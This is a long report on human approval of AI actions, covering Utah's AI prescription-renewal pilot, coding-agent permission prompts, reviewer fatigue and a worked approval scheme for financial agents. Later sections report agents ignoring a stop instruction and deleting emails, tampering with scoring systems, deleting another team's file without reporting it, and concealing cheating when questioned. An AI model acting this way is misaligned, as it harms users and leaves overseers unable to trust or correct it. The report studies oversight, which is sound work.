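A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system compares the label with Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, to see whether another prescriber has changed the dose. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

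The AI may not start a new medicine or change a dose. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient can ask for one at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The agreement lists about 190 medicines, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. It excludes controlled drugs, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The state also said it had excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it did not apply this exclusion strictly. Four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed requiring blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and for long-term users of some blood thinners. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and stopping the AI from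 renewing short courses of steroids. All of these drugs were on the list that clinical experts had reviewed before the launch.

The AI does not always see the patient's medical record, which might show failing kidneys or a recent pregnancy. The state considered requiring access to the record unless the patient agreed to a video appointment, but decided against it, partly because, by one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free appointment, and note why any refuse. According to the memorandum, doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full record, although records matter most for long-term conditions, which are what Doctronic handles.

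### The first five months

The agreement has three phases. Doctors review the renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The company's founders described the first phase differently, telling Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The drug list has at least nine categories, so doctors would review at least 2,250 renewals. Under the agreement, the first phase covers 250 patients across about 190 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug, so doctors might never see a renewal of some of the rarer ones.

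Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, which it says come from a small sample. They work out as follows:

| What happened | Out of every 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal but the first doctor wanted more information | 6 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was right | 19 |
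| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was too cautious | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted something more, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed those cases and agreed with the AI in most of them, so at least one doctor agreed with 97% of the recommendations.

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also have sent the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

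Utah officials told the state's medical board in a presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, much of the 9% may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. But both doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, both could miss the same problem.

Before the pilot, Doctronic said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure came from a study of 500 urgent-care appointments, co-written by the company's two founders. The study compared treatment plans, which is a different task from checking whether someone should stay on a medicine for another three months.

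The reviewing doctors also work with Doctronic, so they have some of the same reasons to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors. The state has started an independent evaluation. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, which the company says covers identity checks and retrieving medical records. Even if the whole fee went to the review, it would pay for only 72 seconds of a doctor's time at $200 an hour. Doctronic probably loses money on every renewal that a doctor checks, so it has a strong reason to want the third phase to begin.

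### Harm that the reports could miss

Doctronic must report to the state each month how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or patient harm it learns of. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where the AI and the doctors disagreed as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

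The absence of incidents is reassuring only if Doctronic would hear about them. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company does not alert a patient's regular doctor to a renewal, although the renewal goes into the Surescripts database. If the patient later develops kidney trouble, the regular doctor may treat it without connecting it with Doctronic. Asking patients and their doctors about any problems a few months after each renewal would give the state better evidence.

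### The medical bodies' objections

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued mainly that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check whether the dose is still right, and that a patient who renews without that check could stay on an unsuitable medicine for years.

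The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026), officials replied that patients were already getting the normal standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was also worried about the period after it, when the AI would issue renewals without waiting for a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

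The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued that agreement rates alone can't show that the AI is safe to use on its own. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence first, including on whether the AI misses important problems. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If the reviewing doctors have that bias, a high agreement rate partly measures how much they defer to the AI.

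Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, feared that doctors' supervision would become rubber-stamping and asked for records of when doctors override the AI. Doctors wanted more information in 9% of cases, which suggests that these reviewers were not simply approving everything. A drop in that share to nearly zero without any improvement in the software would be more worrying.

Doctronic's founders replied that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. They cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Delay harms people, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may be worse off than one whose renewal gets only a brief check. But Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription, and that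 includes patients who can't afford the medicine. In the spring, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot had any benefit.

### Who pays if a renewal harms someone

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but sets no minimum level of insurance, whereas the SRA sets a minimum for Garfield.

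Doctronic's terms of service also seemed to conflict with the idea that it would be accountable for the AI's decisions. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to the greater of $200 or six months of the customer's fees. At $4 a renewal, the limit would almost always have been $200. The state found these terms in its May review and proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. It later told the medical board that the pilot's improvements included updates to the terms.

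Even without those terms, a patient might struggle to establish who was at fault. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out how liability applies, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. She considers most of the drugs on the list low-risk.

### What 250 correct renewals can prove

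Suppose doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors at all. The AI could still have a low error rate and have been lucky. If it gets a proportion *p* of renewals wrong, the chance that *n* renewals in a row are all correct is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

The usual approach is to find the error rate at which *n* renewals in a row would be free of errors only 5% of the time. For small error rates, this is about 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 renewals, it gives 1.2%. A perfect first batch would therefore rule out error rates above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but it would not rule out lower rates.

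| Renewals with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors this would mean in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Whether 1.2% is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are. Renewing an antihistamine for someone who no longer needs it does little harm, but wrongly renewing a blood thinner could kill. To rule out a fatal error rate above one in 10,000, doctors would need to review 30,000 renewals without finding such an error, far more than the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases.

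The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 250 renewals rules out only error rates above 2.4%. It also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones, who may be healthier or more careful than average.

The result applies only to the version of the software that the doctors tested. They found it overcautious, and Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines. That may be sensible, since almost a third of its referrals to doctors seemed unnecessary. But a less cautious version could make errors that the old one avoided, and the earlier reviews would give little indication of how many. The state's published data sheet said it wasn't rushing to reduce the caution, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's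 AI prescribing pilot*. A stricter rule would restart the count of reviews after any change that makes the AI approve more.

### When the checking falls away

Utah set firmer conditions for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines under a later agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the pass marks that Legion has to meet:

| | Garfield | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
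| Checks at the start | Co-founder watches all documents | Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before issue | Doctors review the first 250 requests before issue |
| Next stage | Samples based on risk | Doctors review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards | Doctors review the next 1,000 requests afterwards |
| Long-term checks | Samples based on risk | 5% to 10% a month | Random monthly samples |
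| Test for moving on | Co-founder's confidence | Agreement rate, with no set figure | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |

Neither Doctronic's 91% nor its more flattering 97% would pass Legion's first test. Legion's patients may be easier or harder to assess, so the companies' rates aren't perfectly comparable. Still, it is odd that Doctronic has no pass mark when it covers a much wider range of medicines. The state therefore has to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results, while Doctronic is waiting to expand.

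Legion's pass mark is also less demanding than it looks. It allows four disagreements in the first 250 requests, and a system with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6% would still have a 5% chance of passing. A pass mark is more useful if disagreements over a doctor's preference, such as for another blood test, are counted separately from mistakes that could put someone in hospital.

Monthly samples are better at showing a general decline than at catching rare errors. If Doctronic issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a random 5% sample would miss all ten in about 60% of months. Even when a reviewer found one, the patient might already have taken the medicine. It would make sense to keep reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sample the rest, and the state's proposals for blood thinners would partly do this.

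The agreement does not set an error rate above which full review would resume. Utah can change or cancel the pilot at any time, but a rule agreed in advance would be easier to enforce than a decision made once thousands of patients rely on the service.

### Doctronic in late 2026

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but in August doctors were still reviewing every one. On 12 October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the reduction in human oversight as a plan. The agreement's original term ended on 24 October. The state could extend it once, by up to a year, but it is unclear whether the state has done so.

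The wider programme has grown before its first pilot has finished. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists four companies with pilots and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined. One of the newer pilots, according to Yesil, involves first-time prescriptions for acne, which go beyond what Doctronic's AI is allowed to do. The state has also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

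One long-term option that officials have put to the board is to license AI systems much as states license doctors. A system would first complete FDA-evaluated training and a "digital residency" under state monitoring, just as a newly qualified doctor works under supervision before practising alone. Unlike most doctors, though, an AI can change overnight, because a software update can alter every decision it makes. The licence would therefore have to specify which updates send the system back to supervised practice.

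## What people do when AI agents ask for permission

Doctors questioned 9% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended. Programmers question far fewer of the requests they get from AI coding assistants, agents that write software and run commands on the programmer's computer. Many of these assistants ask before taking a risky step, so their use is the largest trial so far of approving an agent's actions one at a time. No law requires the programmers' consent and no regulator will punish them for giving it carelessly, but like legally required approvers, they read one request after another and decide whether to let the agent go ahead.

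### How a permission prompt works

Claude Code, a coding assistant made by Anthropic, is one of the best documented. In manual mode it pauses before running most commands that could change something. It shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and the exact command, which in this case is "npm test". Anthropic lists these possible answers in its documentation:

- Yes, this once.
- Yes, and don't ask again for commands that start the same way.
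- Yes, and switch to "auto mode", in which software reviews the agent's actions instead. Some prompts leave this out.
- No.

The user can answer yes or no, with or without a comment. If the user refuses and adds a comment, the agent receives the reason and continues working. It normally stops if the user refuses without commenting.

Choosing "Don't ask again" approves a small class of actions, and for commands the approval also covers future sessions on the same project. Programmers can also write permission rules themselves, including rules that always forbid a command, and a ban overrides any permission. The program around the AI model enforces these rules, so the model can't ignore them. An instruction typed to the agent isn't enforced this way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an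 agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

The rules have gaps because they match a command's text, not its effect. A ban on "git push", which uploads code, misses the same command written as "git -C . push". Users also write permissions that are far too broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python, and such a script can do almost anything. Brokers made the same mistake when they set order limits at 5,000% of normal trading volume.

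Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 let users write rules. All 21 involved a person in some way, and Wang and colleagues wrote that none relied on an AI model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

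The alternatives to frequent prompts are not very good. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant interruptions and an automatic reviewer they couldn't see into or control much. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and didn't let users approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a web browser, didn't let users set permissions for the browser.

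### How often people say yes

Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, they were accepting 97%.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting a task. They may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how many dangers they avoided. But it shows that people will push back when they get one readable proposal at the start instead of dozens of commands during the task. For the pension transfer in the opening example, one review of the whole transaction would probably get more attention than separate prompts for the valuation, the new account and each form.

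Many users eventually stop answering prompts altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Some of the rise may come from people changing a default setting they never liked, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's reprint of the study.

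Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone, such as code, since programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments.

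Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked programmers and other software workers what they do when a prompt appears. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
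| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

People could choose more than one answer. They were also describing their own diligence, so the real figures are probably less flattering. One interviewee said that reading every request "really is exhausting". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

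### Why a high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping

Most of the requests are for routine commands that a careful person would also approve, so a 97% approval rate does not necessarily mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping. The approval rate depends on the share of requests that are bad (*b*), the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses (*d*), and the share of sound requests that the reviewer refuses (*f*).

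**approval rate = 1 − (b × d) − ((1 − b) × f)**

A reviewer who catches every bad request and one who catches none can have approval rates only one percentage point apart. Suppose 1% of requests are bad and both reviewers refuse 2% of the sound ones. The first reviewer approves about 97% of all requests, and the second approves about 98%.

The approval rate is more informative when someone knows how many requests are bad. If 10% were bad, reviewers who approved 97% of all requests could have caught at most 30% of the bad ones. If a regulator doesn't know the share of bad requests and looks for reviewers who approve nearly everything, as the Financial Stability Board's draft suggested, it will also flag good reviewers whose agents make few bad requests.

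The better measure is *d*, the detection rate. To calculate it, someone has to either have experts re-check a sample to find out which requests were bad or plant bad requests among the real ones.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

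These testers had less to lose than a programmer working on a real project, since the code wasn't theirs. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall over time, because people who click without reading also get through more prompts. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was about to make its agents run by default in auto mode, which lets them work longer without stopping. Even so, the commands were meant to be obvious, and six out of seven testers approved them.

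Yan found a much higher detection rate among people outside the software industry. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing the user's trip publicly. The 34 people who had to decide on every action refused about 60% of the excessive ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

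Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an action nobody had requested but many people might welcome. They refused about 68% of the others. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain English, in a session of about 11 minutes. A programmer can answer that many prompts in a single task.

Putting the figures side by side shows how little is known about most reviewers:

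| Reviewers | Requests approved | Bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | 97% | Unknown |
| Anthropic's paid testers | Not published | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | About 73% | About 60% |
| First doctors checking Doctronic's renewals | 91% | Unknown |

Legion Health's pass mark in Utah has the same weakness, because doctors who had stopped reading would help the company to pass.

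### Rules and automatic reviewers as a remedy for fatigue

If people tire of prompts, one remedy is to show them fewer. Yan had a second group of 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action.

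It isn't clear why they did worse. Setting the rules may have made them feel that whatever reached them had already passed a check. The groups may also have differed, because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. Participants in all the groups said they felt highly in control, which suggests that an approver's confidence is a poor guide to how well they are checking.

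A third group of 44 users had an AI model that approved actions it classified as safe and referred the others to the user. The model referred all seven excessive actions, but the users approved 46% of them, so referring the right actions was not enough without proper review by the users.

Anthropic's auto mode goes further and blocks actions itself. Most commands that could do damage go to a second AI model, which either allows or blocks them. Auto mode asks the user for approval after it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. Given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%.

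Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic said it would extend the mode to most of its other apps. Within months of Wang and colleagues' survey, software had become the first reviewer for many users.

This is a serious argument against requiring a person to approve every action. If software catches six times as many dangerous commands, a rule that requires human approval could make customers less safe. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the checker missed 17%. In those missed cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asked the agent to tidy up some proposed changes had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's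 history. Similarly, a pension saver who tells an agent to "sort out my pensions" has not clearly agreed to give up a guaranteed income.

A firm could still use such software and answer for its mistakes, as a US broker answers for its automatic order limits.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Experiments in medicine have tested how trained professionals check an AI's recommendations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked, and the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the scores. The first ten scores were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

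| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is probably much higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. But a lower error rate might make doctors more likely to miss a mistake when there is one, because a doctor who hardly ever sees mistakes has less reason to look for them.

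In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes this study and others which found that people defer to the software more when its output is harder to verify. A scheme that sends the hardest cases to a person may therefore be sending the ones where that person is most likely to defer to the software.

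Having the AI explain its recommendations doesn't consistently help, according to the same review, and sometimes increases people's trust in wrong ones. A fluent explanation might, for example, lead an approver to trust a bad pension transfer.

Experience seems to help more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of being misled were about 90% lower among the more senior residents. The effect is very large but the sample is very small, and seniority takes years of training that a short course can't provide. The evidence for courses is more tentative. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from AI support if they are also trained to use it. However, doctors could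 make better diagnoses overall without catching more of the AI's mistakes.

As a simple precaution, approvers could record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. A pension specialist could look at the valuation and the customer's circumstances, then write down "transfer" or "stay" before seeing what the agent proposed. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but it would at least show whether the approver had a view of their own.

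### Relying on the agent's own account

A Claude Code prompt shows the command that will run and the agent's own description of it. A programmer who reads only the description, such as "Run the test suite", is trusting the agent to have described the command accurately. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6% of respondents had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what the interviewee expected.

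Some AI models misbehave much more often than others when they work as agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the system that scores their work. Across 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

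In one test run that Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It finished without filing a report, so an approver who relied on its reports would have had nothing to read.

Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested in cybersecurity exercises tried to cheat at least some of the time. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not consistently admit what they had done when asked, and said it was wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. This matters because 67% of Salerno and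 colleagues' respondents check an agent's reasoning or logs to see what it has done.

AI agents can cheat to pass an approver's checklist. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed a set of visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. If a pension agent learns that approvers look only for a valuation and a signed form, it could supply both for an unsuitable transfer. Approvers should therefore vary some of what they check.

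The main protection is to check evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Anthropic applies this principle to its automatic checker, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations. Anthropic wanted to stop the agent from persuading the checker to make a bad decision, and in tests the checker performed worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands. For the pension transfer, the approver could get the valuation directly from the old scheme and confirm the fees with the new platform.

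### When the approver has a licence to lose

Several things ought to make a licensed professional more careful than a programmer. They are approving what happens to someone else's money or health, a regulator can end their career, and their signature stays on file. They may also know much more about the decision than the typical user knows about a command. Programmers do seem to respond to higher stakes, since 30.8% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

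The 13.6% detection rate is therefore probably too pessimistic for a pension specialist who reviews 24 transfers a day. But wrong suggestions misled the radiologists, who were professionals too. They might have been more careful in a clinic, since no patient depended on their answers in the experiment. Still, a licence gives someone a reason to check only if they expect careless approvals to come to light. Cigna's doctors had licences to lose, yet signed off denials in an average of 1.2 seconds, and Huisamen had a career to lose at London Capital & Finance.

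Fear of punishment can also lead approvers to refuse too many requests, so a regulator would need to measure how many sound requests each approver refuses, as well as how many bad ones.

Unlike most licensed approvers, programmers often find out quickly when they have made a mistake. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the program may stop working within minutes, and the programmer will read the next request more carefully. Someone who wrongly approves the transfer of a £300,000 pension may not learn of the mistake for 20 years, by which time they will have approved thousands more transfers.

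## An approval scheme for AI agents, worked through

Tarn is a fictional technology company with no financial licence. Its AI agents manage customers' savings and pensions on other firms' platforms, and they propose 50,000 account actions a day. Suppose the law lets the agents act only with the consent of a licensed approver. The figures for Tarn are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real firm would have to measure its own.

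### Sorting the 50,000 actions

The agents may never change their own limits, approve another agent's request, delete records, or send money to a bank account added in the past two days. The platforms block these actions, so the ban does not depend on the agents obeying it.

Certavixx Technologies argued in its response to the FSB's consultation that good controls elsewhere should not make up for certain failings, such as unrestricted access to customers' funds or an untested emergency stop. That seems right, because otherwise a company could offset a dangerous gap with good paperwork.

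The other actions depend on how much a mistake could cost and whether anyone could undo it. A filter, made up of fixed rules and software that looks for unusual requests, picks out the ones that go to a person:

| Treatment | Examples | Actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Class approval | Address changes, switches between listed funds, withdrawals under £1,000 | 48,000 |
| Individual sign-off, 3 minutes | Larger withdrawals up to £10,000, anything the software flags | 1,900 |
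| Individual sign-off, 20 minutes | Pension transfers, withdrawals over £10,000 | 100 |

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses the term "delegation envelope" for the actions approved as a class. An action falls inside the envelope only if the agent has understood the request, used permitted evidence, followed the permitted method and has the authority to act. In the paper's example, an agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, and must ask about anything else.

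Software often can't be certain that an action meets all four conditions, so Armesto and Kolb would demand more confidence for more serious actions:

**act alone only if P(all four conditions are met) ≥ the threshold for that level of harm**

If the software assigns each of the four conditions a 99% probability of being met, and the conditions are independent, the probability that all four are met is only about 96%. That may be enough for an address change but not for a £900 withdrawal.

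Armesto and Kolb also point out that an institution may allow each step separately but forbid the combination. If Tarn's only limit were £1,000 per withdrawal, an agent could make 15 withdrawals of £900 in a day and take out £13,500 without anyone checking. The class approval therefore also needs a limit on each customer's daily total. Ramasamy Seranthaiya, who also responded to the FSB, adds that any agent created by another must inherit its limits. Otherwise an agent could get round a limit by starting a second one.

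### Who approves, and what they see

The approver is a licensed firm whose permission covers savings and pensions, much like the product-by-product permission that section 21 approvers now need. Reviewing the 100 large cases takes 33 hours a day, and reviewing the other 1,900 takes 95. Each reviewer spends six and a half hours of a shift reviewing, so the approver needs 20 of them. Only those with a pensions qualification may sign off transfers. If each reviewer costs £75 an hour for an eight-hour day, the team costs £12,000 a day, or 24p for each of the 50,000 actions.

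The reviewer sees the exact instruction the platform will receive, the customer's original request, and documents straight from their source. Seranthaiya would also show reviewers what the system did not consider. For a pension transfer, it would help to know that the agent never looked up what the customer's husband would receive if she died. London Capital & Finance's verification schedule had nowhere to record that sort of omission.

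Reviewers also need protection from deliberate overload. Stephen T, an individual respondent, warned the FSB that attackers could send large numbers of harmless-looking requests to get reviewers into the habit of approving. Tarn's software therefore pauses any agent whose requests suddenly increase and holds the extra requests.

Design Pty, another respondent, complained that the FSB's draft relied on human approval without explaining how anyone creates an approval or verifies it later. In this scheme, the approver's software attaches an electronic signature to the exact instruction, and the platforms reject anything from Tarn that lacks one. If the agent changes the amount or the payee after approval, the signature no longer matches. The software signs routine actions automatically if they fall within the class limits.

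The approver also keeps a record of who asked for the action and on what authority, which facts the approver relied on, and which version of the rules applied. *Governance Before Action* (Sprung, 2026) proposes a record like this so that an outsider can reconstruct the decision without relying on the model's explanation. In Sprung's design, a model may propose an action but can never authorize it.

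Finally, Tarn tells the customer about each action and gives a reference number for challenging it. Developers seem to have paid little attention to this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. Forty clearly explained how the agent uses tools, six clearly explained where a person or rule can stop it, two how to recover from a bad action, and one how someone could challenge an action. Companies may have controls that they don't describe in public, so these counts are better evidence of what outsiders can check than of which controls exist.

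### Who pays, and what stands behind the signature

The regulator assigns Tarn an approver at random from those with the right permission, as Gujarat did with its auditors. The approver serves for three years. Tarn pays a fixed sum into a common fund, and the approver receives the same amount whether it consents or refuses. The approver may not sell Tarn anything else, which avoids the conflict of interest that Equity for Growth had.

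A customer who loses money through a bad action can claim the full loss from either Tarn or the approver, and the two firms then settle how much each will bear. This protects customers if one of the firms closes.

The approver's capital or insurance has to cover the losses from a mistake that repeats until someone notices it. Suppose an agent starts misreading one kind of pension guarantee, and the reviewers miss it too. If the fault costs customers £20,000 on each of ten transfers a day and continues for 20 working days, they lose £4 million. The approver therefore needs at least £4 million in capital or insurance. If it could show that it would find such a fault in five days, £1 million might be enough, which gives it a reason to pay for monitoring.

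techUK, a trade body for technology companies, listed the role of insurance as one of three gaps in the FSB's draft. An insurer would have trouble pricing this cover at first because nobody has much data on agents' mistakes. Until it can, approvers may have to hold the capital themselves, which would keep many small firms out of the business.

### When the agent changes

The approval applies to one version of the agent, including its model, instructions, tools and permissions. Some banks already do something like this internally. The FSB described banks that "certify" an agent for use within set boundaries and record its status in an inventory.

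Certavixx Technologies would reassess a system after events such as a new model, a new tool, a different group of customers or unusual behaviour. A yearly review could come months after an overnight update had changed how the agent behaves, and would waste money on an agent that hadn't changed.

Another company supplies Tarn's model, so Tarn may not know when it has changed. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) told the FSB that financial firms depend on what AI suppliers disclose and may lack the bargaining power to demand more. The scheme therefore allows Tarn to use only fixed versions of a model, from suppliers that promise notice of changes. If a supplier makes an unannounced change, the class approval lapses, and the agents can prepare actions but not carry them out.

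To get the approval back, Tarn runs the new version on a small share of customers, and reviewers check its first 3,000 proposals, as Utah did on a smaller scale with prescription renewals. At three minutes per proposal, the review takes 23 reviewer-days and costs about £14,000. If one proposal in 200 is normally bad, the batch should contain about 15 bad ones, and reviewers who catch 70% would find ten or eleven. If they found more than 20, the new version would probably be worse than the old one.

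### The bad actions that still go through

Call an action bad if a competent person who knew all the facts would refuse it, and suppose Tarn's agents propose 250 of them a day. The filter sends 80% of these, or 200, to the reviewers, who catch 70% of what they see, or 140. The reviewers miss 60 and never see the other 50, so 110 go through. In general:

**bad actions that go through = bad actions proposed × (1 − share sent to review × share caught)**

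Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

| Change | Bad actions a day that go through |
|---|---|
| None | 110 |
| Filter sends 90% of bad actions to review | 93 |
| Filter sends all of them | 75 |
| Reviewers catch 80% of what they see | 90 |
| Reviewers catch everything they see | 50 |
| Reviewers catch 13.6%, like Anthropic's paid testers | 223 |
| Agents propose 125 bad actions instead of 250 | 55 |

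Halving the number of bad proposals does almost as much good as making the reviewers perfect, and it delays nobody. It is the job of Tarn's engineers, who don't work for the approver, which is a good reason to make Tarn liable alongside the approver.

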